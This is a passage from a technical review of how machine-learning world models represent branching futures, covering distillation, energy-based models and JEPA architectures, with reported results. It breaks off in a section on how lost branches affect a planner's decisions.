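The other common way is distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns to imitate a slow "teacher". In distribution matching distillation (DMD), the student minimises its KL divergence from the teacher, averaged over the student's own samples. At the fork, a student that can produce both roads still minimises this loss by matching the true probabilities. But *CoDMD* (2026) proves that a student that can produce only one mode minimises it by choosing the most likely one. Here that is the left road, where the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36, compared with −ln 0.3 = 1.20 for the right.

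Even a capable student model can fail to recover a lost branch. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) points out that because the loss uses only the student's samples, it can't bring back a mode the student has stopped producing. For example, if no sample ever goes to the right, nothing in training shows that this branch is missing.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, measured the loss of variety in five image generators. For each text prompt, they generated 256 images from every student and its teacher, then scored the best of the first one, two, four and so on. With a single image, every student scored higher than its teacher. With more images, the teacher scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons because the student's extra images were too similar.

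How much variety the students lost depended heavily on the training method. Students trained to match the teacher's distribution lost the most. Those trained to reach the same endpoint from different points on the teacher's path kept more, and one of them did better than its teacher on all four tests. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in models that generate video in a few steps.

### What is known about interactive video models

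An interactive video model generates the next frames while a person or an agent chooses the actions, so it has to be fast. There is little public evidence on how varied these models' futures are. Alonso and colleagues trained a version of DIAMOND on 87 hours of the shooting game *Counter-Strike*, and people can play inside it at ten frames per second. They report that when a player walks up to a wall, the model may lose the earlier location from its short memory and generate a different area or weapon, which is an unwanted change of branch. They left measuring the model's abilities to future work.

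The closest measurements come from *Uncertainty DMD* (Duan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied two distilled models that generate video in short chunks from a text prompt. Given the same prompt, the models produced nearly the same video from different starting noise. To find out where the variety was lost, the researchers had the teacher generate some chunks and the distilled student generate others. The score in the table is roughly the number of different videos in a set.

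| First chunk | Later chunks | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 4.9 |
| Teacher | Student | 4.6 |
| Student | Teacher | 3.6 |
| Student | Student | 3.6 |

Almost all of the loss happened in the first chunk. The later chunks continued what the first had started, and 94% to 97% of their variation came from differences in the earlier video rather than from new noise.

This could be a serious problem for a world model. Its first frames come from a camera or a game, so they are the same in every rollout, and any branching has to come from the later noise. But the percentages don't prove that branches are missing. Earlier frames determine the scene and most of what follows, so later chunks should depend heavily on them even in a perfect model.

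*Where and When to Force* (2026) measures which parts of a video lose variety when a model is distilled. It compares distilled models that generate videos of talking people with their teacher, using different starting noise. The variation between videos fell by 39.7% in the area showing the person, which has the most ways to move, but by only 3.0% in the background.

Developers are trying to make the samples more varied. Duan and colleagues add random changes to the first chunk and to the stored history, which increased variety at similar visual quality. *sDMD* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss that pulls the student's samples towards modes it has missed, and reports more variety than an improved form of DMD with two to four steps. *DistillAlign* (2026) lists several other methods that penalise a student for leaving out what the teacher can produce. However, more variety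 doesn't guarantee correct branch probabilities.

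## What does an energy-based model do differently?

An energy-based model scores a proposed future instead of producing one. The score, *F*(*x*, *y*), is called the energy. It is low when the future *y* is compatible with the past *x* and high when it isn't. For example, Dawid and LeCun say that slow driving should have a low energy when there is snow. To make a prediction, a program searches for a *y* with a low energy.

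An energy-based model can assign low energy to several futures at once, so it can accept both branches of a fork without averaging them. But the energies don't automatically give the probability of each branch, and the model can still lose branches during training or search.

### Two wells at the fork

Let *z* choose the road, with *m*₀ = −1 for the left and *m*₁ = +1 for the right. The energy of a position *y* together with a choice of road is the squared distance between them:

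*E*(*y*, *z*) = (*y* − *m*_z)².

The model computes the energy for both values of *z* and keeps the lower one, so *F*(*y*) is the minimum of *E*(*y*, *z*) over *z*. (The formulas omit the past *x* because it is the same throughout.) The curve of *F*(*y*) has two wells, one at each road.

A point predictor also has an energy, the squared distance from its single prediction. At the fork, this energy is (*y* + 0.4)². Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that such an energy has only one minimum, which the network finds in one pass.

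| Proposed position | Energy with two wells | Point predictor's energy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (left road) | 0 | 0.36 |
| −0.4 (no road) | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0 (no road) | 1 | 0.16 |
| +1 (right road) | 0 | 1.96 |

The two-well model gives its best score to the two real futures and a worse score to everything else, including the future that the point predictor scores best, which never happens.

However, the energy is zero at the bottom of both wells, and the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 do not appear in the formula. If 99% of cars went left, the energies would not change.

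### Turning energies into probabilities

The standard way to get probabilities from energies is the Gibbs distribution:

P(*y* | *x*) = exp(−β*F*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*), where *Z*(*x*) = ∫ exp(−β*F*(*x*, *y′*)) d*y′*.

The number β controls how quickly the probability falls as the energy rises. With β = 50, each well at the fork becomes a bell curve of width 0.1. Equal wells give each road a probability of one half. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 require the right-hand well to be higher by ln(0.7/0.3)/50, or about 0.017, and odds of 99 to 1 require a difference of about 0.092.

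The width of a well also affects its probability, so comparing the lowest points of two wells is not enough to tell which branch is more likely. If the right-hand well were as deep as the left one but twice as wide, it would get two thirds of the probability.

The normalising constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model computes one at every step, since its softmax is a Gibbs distribution whose energies are the negated logits. Its sum covers only the vocabulary, whereas the sum for a video frame would cover every possible frame and have to be repeated for each new history. The chain rule avoids summing over every possible frame.

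### Does a decision need probabilities?

Because of this difficulty, LeCun proposes doing without normalised probabilities. Dawid and LeCun argue that a system driving a car only has to choose the correct answer, so the exact probabilities of the other answers don't matter as long as they are lower. They compare this to chess, where a program can choose its next move by comparing scores. Without normalisation, developers can also train with many more kinds of loss.

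Dawid and LeCun acknowledge two disadvantages of energy-based models. Uncertainty is harder to interpret, and combining separately trained models isn't straightforward because their energies are in arbitrary units.

The chess example shows that an agent can rank its own options without probabilities. But a world model also has to predict things the agent doesn't control. If a pedestrian at the kerb may cross or wait, both futures can have an energy of zero. Whether a driver should brake hard depends on whether the chance of crossing is one in two or one in a million.

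LeCun's own design seems to need probability weights. In his 2022 paper, the agent's objective is to keep its average energy low, where "energy" means the agent's discomfort rather than the incompatibility of two observations. Dawid and LeCun write that the agent should minimise its cost "or, even better", its expected cost, which is an average weighted by probability.

One solution is to assign the probabilities to *z*, as models with a prior do, since two numbers are easy to normalise. Dawid and LeCun allow for this, noting that drawing *z* from a probability distribution makes the model probabilistic. The objection to normalising, which is strong for a direct sum over all frames, is therefore weak for a short list of branches.

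### How training can flatten the energy

If training only lowers the energy of the futures that occur in the data, a flexible model can learn to give every future a low energy, which is known as collapse. A point predictor avoids this because its energy always rises with distance from its one prediction.

Suppose *z* at the fork can be any number, and the model learns to set *m*_z = *z*. Every possible position then matches some value of *z* exactly, so *F* is zero everywhere. The positions in the training data get zero energy, but so does a car at −0.4. Dawid and LeCun warn that any model that can make several predictions for one input can collapse. This includes a JEPA, whose energy is the distance between predicted and actual features, because its encoders can give every input the same features.

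### Contrastive training

Contrastive methods prevent collapse by lowering the energy of the observed future and raising the energy of others. The choice of loss determines whether the model also learns how likely each future is.

One common loss, InfoNCE, mixes the real outcome *y* with several counterexamples *ŷ*ⱼ and trains the model to pick it out:

−ln [exp(−*F*(*y*)) / (exp(−*F*(*y*)) + Σ exp(−*F*(*ŷ*ⱼ)))].

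If each counterexample at the fork is equally likely to come from either road, the expected loss is lowest when the right road's energy is 0.85 above the left road's. A language model needs the same gap between its logits for "left" and "right".

Another loss, the hinge loss, is zero once the real outcome's energy is lower than the counterexample's by a margin *m*:

max(0, *F*(*y*) − *F*(*ŷ*) + *m*).

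With the same counterexamples, the best solution gives the right road an energy exactly *m* higher than the left road's. The difference is *m* whether 51% or 99% of cars go left, so the model learns which road is more common but not by how much.

Contrastive training becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. Ten counterexamples can cover one coordinate fairly well. Covering two equally well takes 100, and covering the 12,288 colour values of a small frame would take 10^12,288. Dawid and LeCun therefore doubt that contrastive methods will lead to autonomous intelligence.

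In practice, developers look for counterexamples where the model's energy is wrongly low, rather than trying to cover the whole space. Maximum-likelihood training draws these counterexamples from the model's own Gibbs distribution, which requires a long random search at every training step. Many methods shorten the search by starting from real data. Dai and Du caution that these short searches rarely reach low-energy regions far from the data, so training rarely corrects the energy there.

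### Regularised training

Regularised methods instead limit how much of the space can have low energy. At the fork, if *z* can take only two values, at most two positions can have zero energy. Developers can also give *z* few dimensions, make most of its entries zero, or add noise to it, as variational training does.

Dawid and LeCun prefer regularised methods because they are less likely to suffer as the number of dimensions grows. But the limit on *z* has to suit the number of branches. If *z* can take only one value, training on squared distance makes the model predict the average again, −0.4. If it can take too many, some wells may end up where there is no road.

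When *z* can take only a few values, lowering the minimum energy is the same as *k*-means clustering, one of Dawid and LeCun's examples. It is also the same as correcting only the best of several guesses, so it too can drop a rare branch. The frequency of each branch affects where the wells go, but the model doesn't store that frequency.

### Finding a future with low energy

*How Generative Models Generate* (2026) points out that a trained energy function doesn't directly provide a method for producing predictions, so the model still needs one.

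The simplest method is gradient descent, which starts from a random *y* and repeatedly moves it a short way downhill. At the fork, a start at −0.4 leads to −1 and a start at +0.2 leads to +1. If the starting points come from a bell curve centred on 0, half of the predictions go to each road. Raising the right-hand well by 0.017, which would give the correct Gibbs probabilities, changes the left road's share only from 50% to 50.2%. With that change, always choosing the lowest-energy *y* would send every car left.

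Another method, Langevin sampling, adds the right amount of random noise to each downhill step. If it runs for long enough with small steps, it visits each well in proportion to its Gibbs probability. It doesn't need the constant *Z*, because *Z* has no effect on the slope. But with β = 50, the probability density halfway between the roads is about 10⁻²² times the density at either road, so a search that starts on the left will practically never cross to the right.

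Diffusion models can avoid this barrier. They learn the score, which is the gradient of the log probability, for data with many different amounts of added noise. For a Gibbs distribution with β = 1, the score is the negative gradient of the energy. With a lot of noise, the two wells merge into one, so the sampler can move towards either road before the barrier forms at lower noise.

The noise also helps the model learn the odds. Without it, the slope close to each road is almost the same whether the odds are 70 to 30 or 99 to 1. The odds affect the slope mainly in the gap between the roads, where there is no data. Noise spreads the training examples into this gap, which Dai and Du describe as a remedy for inaccurate learned scores between separate modes.

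Some models combine the two approaches by training an explicit energy function with a diffusion objective. *Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition* (2025) does this to plan trajectories. Energies can be added together, so if a barrier closes the right-hand road, adding an energy that is high at +1 removes the well there without retraining the model. The two energies need suitable weights, however, because separately trained energies have no common scale.

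### Implicit behavioural cloning

The best-known test of energy-based models against point predictors involves a robot's actions rather than the future of a scene. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to imitate a demonstrator by predicting their action from an observation. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021), Florence, Lynch and colleagues instead used a network that assigns an energy to each proposed action. They trained it with the InfoNCE loss and random counterexamples, then searched for the action with the lowest energy.

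The table compares the success rates of an energy-based model, a network trained on squared error, and a mixture density network on a task where a simulated robot arm pushes a block.

| Task | Energy-based | Squared error | Mixture density |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, exact positions as input | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Two targets in turn, exact positions as input | 99.0% | 89.7% | 99.7% |
| One target, images as input | 100% | 87.0% | 10.0% |

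Florence and colleagues list block pushing among the tasks with several good solutions. But the squared-error model succeeded 98.3% of the time on the simplest version, so averaging can't have done much harm there. When given exact positions, the mixture model did as well as the energy-based one. It failed when given images, but probably not because the task has several solutions, since even the squared-error model did far better. Sweeping particles into a goal also has several solutions, and on that task the best energy-based model scored 82.6 and the best squared-error model 75.6.

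An energy-based model can also do better when there is only one correct action at a time. In one such task, a particle had to reach one place and then switch abruptly to a second goal. Given the same number of demonstrations, the energy-based model succeeded 95% of the time in up to 16 dimensions, while a model trained with squared error did so only up to 8. Florence and colleagues attribute part of their method's success to its ability to represent such sudden changes. On a standard set of tasks without several solutions, its results were mixed: it scored 3.37 on one kitchen task, against 1.76 for squared error, and 1.51 on another, against 2.15.

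Later researchers found the method difficult to train. In *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities*, Antonelo, Couto and Möller (2025) refer to its "known limitations" and change how it chooses counterexamples. They trained driving agents on 36 minutes of simulated driving without telling them the route, so several directions were possible at each junction. Ordinary cloning reached higher driving scores sooner than either energy-based version. Antonelo and colleagues explain that ordinary cloning has an easier task because it only has to predict the average action.

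That score measured distance travelled and obedience to traffic lights, not whether an agent could take different turns. Antonelo and colleagues examined this separately and found that the energy function represented several actions in the same situation, while ordinary cloning did not. However, the search took a lot of computation, with five rounds of scoring 16,384 candidates to choose each action, which consisted of only two numbers.

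Their changes also make the odds less reliable. They take counterexamples from actions anywhere in the training data and add noise, but their loss doesn't correct for how common those actions are. If 70% of all turns are left, and 70% of cars at this fork also go left, the loss is lowest when both roads have the same energy. They also sample rare actions more often in training, which can distort the odds, as it can in the driving model GAIA-1.

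### Energy-Based Transformers

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained without counterexamples. The model starts from a random prediction and improves it with a few steps of gradient descent on the energy. Training then uses an ordinary loss on the final prediction to adjust the energy function, so that the descent ends closer to the real outcome.

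The models had up to 800 million parameters. With increases in quantities such as data and model size, their performance improved at a rate up to 35% higher than a standard transformer's. Extra descent steps and choosing the lowest-energy candidate improved language results by up to 29%. In one comparison, the energy-based model was slightly worse on its training text, with a perplexity of 33.4 against 31.4 (lower is better), but better on three of four other tests.

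In the language experiments, the model refines a list of probabilities for the next token. It can represent both "left" and "right" with a single energy well, for example at the point where "left" has probability 0.7 and "right" has 0.3. Good language results therefore don't show that the energy function can form a separate well for each of two futures.

The video experiments are more like the fork example. The models predicted the compressed features of the next frame, and the energy-based model had a higher error at small sizes but improved over 33% faster with size. But the loss was a blend of squared and absolute error. At the fork, the prediction that minimises this loss is −0.57, which is still between the roads. Random starting points don't help, because the loss trains every final prediction towards the same value.

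Gladstone and colleagues found that the energy was high when the scene was nearly empty and fell once a blue garment came into view. They interpret the energy as a measure of uncertainty. Like the width of a single Gaussian, it can indicate that the next frame is hard to predict without showing what the alternatives are. They also write that their models do poorly on data with many modes, probably because training assumes an energy surface with a single bowl around the right answer.

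*NRGPT* (2025) uses a related design to reformulate a GPT-style language model as movement across an energy landscape. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) uses EBT-Policy, a version for robots, as a baseline.

### Contrastive training on large images

Two members of the Energy-Based Transformers team returned to contrastive training in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026). The model in this paper generates photographs from a category label, such as "lemon". This task has many modes because countless pictures fit one label. The model draws its counterexamples from its own energy function, in a compressed space of 4,096 numbers per image.

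It reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 3.82 on 256 × 256 pixel images, where lower is better. The best comparable diffusion or flow model scored 5.90, or 1.42 with guidance, which strengthens the influence of the label. Training took about six days on four GPUs. These scores are good evidence that contrastive methods can work in high dimensions, although the compression and a pretrained vision model made the task easier.

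The model still loses variety when the search runs for longer. Going from 40 to 80 steps raised precision from 0.65 to 0.81 but lowered recall from 0.65 to 0.51. Lee and colleagues report that longer searches concentrate on the most probable kinds of image. An exact Langevin sampler should get closer to the full distribution with more steps, but they use much less noise than the exact formula requires, about 0.05 instead of 32 for their step size, so their search is closer to plain descent. They tested only still images, so it isn't known how often such a model would choose each branch of a video.

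## Does predicting features instead of pixels solve the problem?

LeCun recommends building world models as joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the features of a future frame instead of its pixels, so they don't have to predict every leaf on every tree. But most JEPA world models make only one prediction, which can still average the left and right roads.

### How a JEPA works

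A JEPA has three parts:

1. An encoder turns the past, *x*, into features.
2. A second encoder turns the future, *y*, into features.
3. A predictor estimates the future's features from the past's features, with the help of a latent variable *z* if the model has one.

Training minimises the distance between the predicted features and those of the real future. A robot can then plan by encoding a picture of its goal and searching for actions whose predicted outcomes have features close to the goal's.

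To prevent collapse, in which every frame gets the same features, LeCun sets four requirements. The features of the past and of the future should each hold as much information as possible, the future's features should be easy to predict, and *z* should carry as little information as possible. Without the last requirement, the predictor could copy the future's features from *z*.

Developers can keep the features informative in several ways. VICReg penalises any feature that varies too little across a batch of examples, and any two features that vary together. Another method computes the target features with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training can't adjust directly. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes these as the standard approaches. Developers can also use a pretrained encoder and leave it unchanged.

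These guards make the features differ from one frame to another, but none of them makes the predictor return more than one future for the same past.

### Invariance and the latent variable

LeCun gives two ways for a JEPA to accept several futures. One is invariance. The encoder gives the same features to frames that differ only in some details, so two videos that differ only in how the leaves move count as the same future. The other is the latent variable *z*. In his version of the fork, the features record the car's position, direction and speed but not the trees beside the road, and *z* is 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right.

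Making the encoder invariant to the leaves removes their contribution to the error, but the predictor still averages the car's two possible positions after the fork. Suppose a future consists of the car's position, which is −1 with probability 0.7 and +1 with probability 0.3, and an unpredictable leaf pattern whose numbers have a total variance of 20. A predictor that makes a single guess for the whole frame has an expected squared error of at least 20.84. If the encoder discards the leaves, the minimum falls by 96% to 0.84. The best prediction for the car is −0.4 in both cases, because squared error adds up over the numbers and the leaves don't affect the car's term.

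The encoder could also omit which road the car takes, and this would bring the error to zero. But if a barrier blocked the right-hand road, a planner using these features couldn't distinguish a car on the open road from one heading for the barrier.

If the features happened to represent the two roads as (1, 0) and (0, 1), like the two words in the language-model example, their average would give the odds of each road. But a planner that only measures the distance to a goal would still treat this average as a single predicted scene.

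The training loss doesn't distinguish the driver's choice, which matters, from the leaves, which don't, because neither can be predicted from the past. Suppose a guard keeps the variance of every feature at about 1. If the odds are the same at every fork, a feature that records the branch adds about 1 to the expected squared error, while a feature that records something predictable, such as the curve of the road, adds almost nothing. An encoder with room for only a few features can therefore lower its loss by dropping the branch.

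LeCun acknowledges that the design of the networks implicitly determines what the features keep. He suggests adding outputs that predict quantities relevant to the task. At the fork, training an output to predict the car's position would favor features that record which road the car takes, but the model would still need *z* to predict both roads.

### Three JEPA world models without z

LeCun is a co-author of three prominent JEPA world models, none of which has the latent variable that his design uses for the fork.

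*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, and trained only the predictor. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each video and predicting their features. It then froze this encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot videos paired with the arm's movements. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained a small encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels.

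| Model | Loss on the features | Latent variable in the predictor | Guard against constant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | squared error | none | frozen encoder |
| V-JEPA 2 | absolute error | none | slowly updated copy of the encoder |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | absolute error | none | frozen encoder |
| LeWorldModel | squared error | none | a penalty called SIGReg |

Zhou and colleagues describe DINO-WM's next features as a draw from a distribution, but they train the model with squared error on a single prediction, so it learns the conditional mean. V-JEPA 2 trains with absolute error, which pushes the prediction for each feature towards its median. Together, these medians may not match any real frame, as with the pixel medians at the three-way junction.

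SIGReg projects the features onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the model if the values along each direction don't follow a standard bell curve. This controls how features vary across all the training examples, but it doesn't represent uncertainty about which future will follow a particular past.

### What these models achieve

All three models can plan. DINO-WM reached goals in six kinds of simulated environment, including navigating mazes, pushing a block and arranging a rope. On the hardest tasks, its success rate was on average 45% higher than that of earlier methods.

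Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms in two labs that did not appear in its training data. The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Each success rate is for ten trials. In one of the labs, they also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with a version of the video generator Cosmos that they had trained further on robot data.

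| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Action sequences tried in each round of search | 800 | 80 |
| Time to choose one action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Reaching a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasping a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasping a box | 20% | 20% |
| Picking up and placing a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Picking up and placing a box | 50% | 0% |

These results are good evidence that predicting features can make planning practical. They don't isolate the effect of predicting features, since the two models also differ in training data, and Cosmos also generates video in a compressed space. The experiments don't test branching futures either, because the model receives the arm's commands and the objects on the table don't move on their own. The robot also takes a new picture after each action, so it doesn't depend on a long rollout. Assran and colleagues report that predictions get less accurate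 over longer rollouts, and the pick-and-place tasks needed pictures of intermediate goals.

In a test on kitchen videos with several possible futures, V-JEPA 2 had to name the action that would begin one second later. A small added network took both the encoder's features and the predicted features and ranked 3,568 possible actions. In one example, the right answer was "wash sink", and the list also included the plausible alternatives "turn on water" and "clean wall". The average recall for the top five answers was 39.7%, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system.

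So a system can name several futures even if its feature predictor returns only one, because the added network scores each action, as a language model scores possible next words. This works when someone has listed the possible outcomes and labelled examples of them, but it doesn't give the world model several futures from which to continue a rollout.

LeWorldModel is much smaller than V-JEPA 2. It has 15 million parameters and represents each frame with 192 numbers. It pushed a T-shaped block to a target in 96% of trials, compared with 92% for DINO-WM, and planned up to 48 times faster. It did worse than DINO-WM in a simple world with two rooms. Its plans cover only five prediction steps, and Maes and colleagues list short horizons as a limitation.

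In their results for a task where a robot arm moves a cube, LeWorldModel's features recorded the gripper's position almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998. The correlation for the gripper's angle was only 0.21, compared with 0.92 for DINOv2's features. That angle can matter for picking something up, so predicting features doesn't guarantee that the encoder discards only irrelevant details.

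The clearest evidence that feature predictors average their futures is still FlowWM's bouncing-shapes test, in which the point predictor also predicted features.

### Branch-JEPA

Song, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Branch-JEPA* that changing a point predictor's loss changes which summary it returns, but not how many futures it returns. Scaling the features to a fixed length doesn't help either. If left is (1, 0) and right is (0, 1), the scaled average is about (0.92, 0.39), which is still between the two.

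Their model returns six sets of future features, which they call successors, and a weight for each. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns five seconds of traffic and a map of the nearby road into 512 features.
2. Six separate predictors each compute one successor from these features.
3. Another network, the router, gives each successor a probability.
4. One shared decoder turns each successor into a path for the next six seconds.

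The model keeps all six paths without averaging them. At the fork, successors with a total weight of 0.7 could represent the left road, and the others could represent the right road.

Song and colleagues tried two ways of training the model. The first, which they call specialisation, corrects only the successor closest to the real future and trains the router to predict which one that will be. The second minimises the energy score of the whole weighted set, for both the features and the decoded paths. They prove that if there are at most six possible futures, the best possible set matches the true distribution exactly. If there are more, it is the closest six-point approximation. Neither result guarantees that training will find this set.

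Branch-JEPA was tested on Argoverse 2, a collection of recorded traffic scenes, with about 200,000 for training and 25,000 for validation. The main comparison has three versions, all trained on the energy score. The second version predicts a single set of features, branches only when it decodes them into paths, and has exactly as many trainable parameters after the encoder as Branch-JEPA. The scores are averages over five training runs, and a lower energy score is better.

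| Version | Sets of future features | Paths | Energy score (metres) | Effective number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard JEPA | 1 | 1 | 2.84 | 1.00 |
| Branching only at the decoder | 1 | 6 | 2.11 | 5.25 |
| Branch-JEPA | 6 | 6 | 2.08 | 5.80 |

Going from one path to six accounts for 95% of the total improvement, and moving the branching from the decoder into the features adds the other 5%. The smaller gain appeared in all five runs, with an average of 0.038 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.045. So on this task, having the model return several futures matters much more than where in the model they separate.

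The version that branches at the decoder can perform this well because its single set of features doesn't have to be an average. Training with the energy score on the paths makes these features encode whatever the decoder needs to produce six different paths. They are like a language model's hidden state, a single list of numbers that can lead to either "left" or "right".

The training method also mattered more than where the model branched. With specialisation, Branch-JEPA scored 2.22, worse than the version that branches only at the decoder. On scenes held out from training, removing the loss on features and training only on the decoded paths barely changed the energy score, from 2.056 to 2.058. The loss on features slightly improved the average distance from the real path and the number of branches in use.

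The weights contributed little. When Song and colleagues fixed every weight at one sixth, the energy score rose only from 2.08 to 2.10. A model with equal weights can still represent unequal odds by placing more successors on one road. At the fork, four successors on the left and two on the right would give probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

Some of the effective branches may differ only in speed, since six seconds is long enough for cars on the same road to end up many metres apart, so the effective number of branches isn't a count of different roads. Merging paths that ended within a metre of each other still left 5.36 effective branches. Weighted by probability, 99.3% of the predicted positions were inside the drivable area. In a separate comparison, however, Branch-JEPA put 1.4 percentage points less probability than a single-path model on paths that stayed inside that area.

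The model also predicts only one vehicle's path, so the test doesn't show whether it would keep the futures of several cars consistent with each other. Its input is positions and map lines instead of camera images, so the encoder had no leaves or shadows to discard, and the experiment can't measure that advantage of predicting features.

Song and colleagues did test specialisation on other data, including a simulated maze with teleporters. Branch-JEPA's predicted steps contained a valid route to the goal in 19.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for a standard JEPA and 3.9% for a mixture density network. But the paper contains no test of closed-loop control, in which the model's predictions determine an agent's actions and the results of those actions become the model's next input, so it is unknown whether Branch-JEPA's extra futures would make a car or robot act better.

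### Distributions over features

*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) adds uncertainty to a JEPA by replacing its single prediction with a probability distribution over future features, trained by a variational method. (VJEPA is separate from V-JEPA, Meta's family of models.) A planner can draw samples from this distribution. Huang tested it on a small artificial system, and *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, notes that the evidence so far is limited to theory and toy experiments. A single Gaussian still can't separate two branches, and Huang's later MDN-VJEPA uses several Gaussians.

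*UWM-JEPA* (2026) is designed for when the agent temporarily can't see what is happening, such as when a lorry hides the car. It represents the agent's belief as a density matrix, a table of numbers that physicists use to describe a system whose exact state is unknown. At each step, the predictor changes this table with a unitary transformation, which works like a rotation. This can move the two possibilities to new states, but it leaves their weights at 0.7 and 0.3. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, the model predicted five steps ahead with an accuracy of 0.77, against 0.53 for a JEPA with an ordinary recurrent memory and the same number of parameters.

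A unitary step can't add uncertainty either. It works when the future depends on something already settled but hidden, like the driver's destination. If true randomness created a new branch while the car was out of view, the model would need an additional mechanism to represent it.

*JEDI* (2026) combines a JEPA with diffusion. Its encoder learns features that help the diffusion model remove noise from future features, so JEDI needs neither a pretrained encoder nor a loss on pixels. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced an earlier version, defines the next features as a sample, so different noise can lead to different futures. On a standard set of Atari games, JEDI was competitive with other methods. It used 43% less memory than a diffusion model of pixels and generated predictions more than three times as fast. These results cover game scores,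 memory and speed, and don't establish that JEDI gives each branch the right probability.

### The case for leaving out detail

Part of LeCun's argument for predicting features doesn't depend on forks. Many details in a video are both unpredictable and useless, such as the texture of a carpet, the ripples on a pond or the leaves of a tree in the wind. A generative model with a latent variable can produce these details, but LeCun objects that it has to include them because its output is a complete frame, whereas a JEPA's encoder can leave them out.

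Some experiments support this. When Maes and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing the image, LeWorldModel's success at pushing the block fell from 96% to 86%, though results varied by several points between runs. They suggest that this loss makes the features record visual details that don't help with control. DINO-WM also performed worse when Zhou and colleagues trained its predictor to reconstruct images. In Huang's artificial system, when models reconstructed the observations, their features captured a strong but irrelevant source of noise, which VJEPA filtered out.

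The tokenisers of generative models also discard detail, as the one with three tokens per view of a maze did, and a planner can use such tokens without decoding them into images. A tokeniser is trained to keep what helps to rebuild the image, which favours anything that covers many pixels, while a JEPA is trained to keep what it can predict. Either method can lose small but important details.

In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun also compares a JEPA to the gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. He expects long-range predictions to need a hierarchy, in which higher levels keep less detail and predict further ahead. His 2022 paper gives the example of a driver who can't predict the exact path of a journey, because it depends on traffic lights and other cars, but can predict roughly when it will end.

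This is convincing for details whose effects cancel out. The random motions of gas molecules average to a steady pressure, but nothing cancels one driver's choice of road. If the left road takes 30 minutes and the right road takes 50, the average arrival time is 36 minutes, a time at which nobody arrives. There are therefore still two possible arrival times after the model has dropped the details of the journey. LeCun suggests representing the alternative routes with a discrete latent variable at the higher level.

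### The case for generating frames

*PAN* (2025), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, argues for keeping predictions tied to pixels. Its model, also called PAN, first predicts the next state of the world as 256 vectors, using a network adapted from a language model. A video diffusion model then turns this state into frames, and training compares these frames with the real video.

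The paper objects that JEPAs collapse unless they use extra penalties or a frozen encoder, and that nothing ties their predicted features to anything that could happen. A frozen encoder such as DINO-WM's prevents collapse, but the predictor can still return features that correspond to no possible scene. Training can detect such errors if the model has to generate the real frames from its predicted state.

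The average of two branches is this kind of impossible state, so the second objection has some merit. But models that generate frames can also average the branches, and those trained on squared error make blurry predictions as a result. PAN can avoid the blur because its decoder learns by flow matching and starts from random noise. A JEPA that samples its features, as JEDI does, could avoid averaging in the same way.

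Majumdar (2026), in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, makes a more practical case. Majumdar used to find the argument for features convincing, but changed his view after using Google's video model Veo to test robot controllers. He gives several reasons why robotics will rely on video models for the next two or three years:

- The task is unambiguous, whereas "predict what is predictable" allows constant features as an answer.
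- Developers can measure the quality of the videos, while a JEPA's training loss may not indicate how useful it is.
- A vision-language model can check several generated videos and reject the unrealistic ones.
- Many robot controllers take camera images as input, so a simulator for testing them has to generate whole images.
- Film and social media companies will pay for better video models whatever happens in robotics.

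These are good reasons to build video models, but the usual quality scores don't measure whether a model gives each future the right probability. Majumdar also lists serious faults in the generated videos. Objects duplicate, vanish or change shape, and quality is poor beyond 20 to 30 seconds.

Majumdar sees the main open question about JEPAs as whether the features they can predict are also the ones a robot needs. The fork is a hard case because the driver's choice is difficult to predict but very important to anyone nearby. Even so, he would bet that JEPAs will be a critical part of robots' world models in about five years, when robots take on longer tasks. He doesn't expect them to replace video models completely, and points to work that already uses a model of features to improve a video generator's output.

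## When does losing the branches harm a decision?

A planner uses a world model's predictions to compare actions, so averaging away the branches, such as the different roads another driver might take, harms a decision only when it changes which action looks best. That depends on how the actions' scores differ between the branches and on who decides which branch occurs.

### The cost at the average future

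Suppose the two roads at the fork are instead two lanes. Another car will end up in the left lane, at −1, with probability 0.7, or in the right lane, at +1, with probability 0.3. An automated car behind it can choose a lane now or wait until the other driver has committed to one. The penalty is 10 for sharing a lane with the other car, 0 for having a lane to itself, and 1 for waiting.

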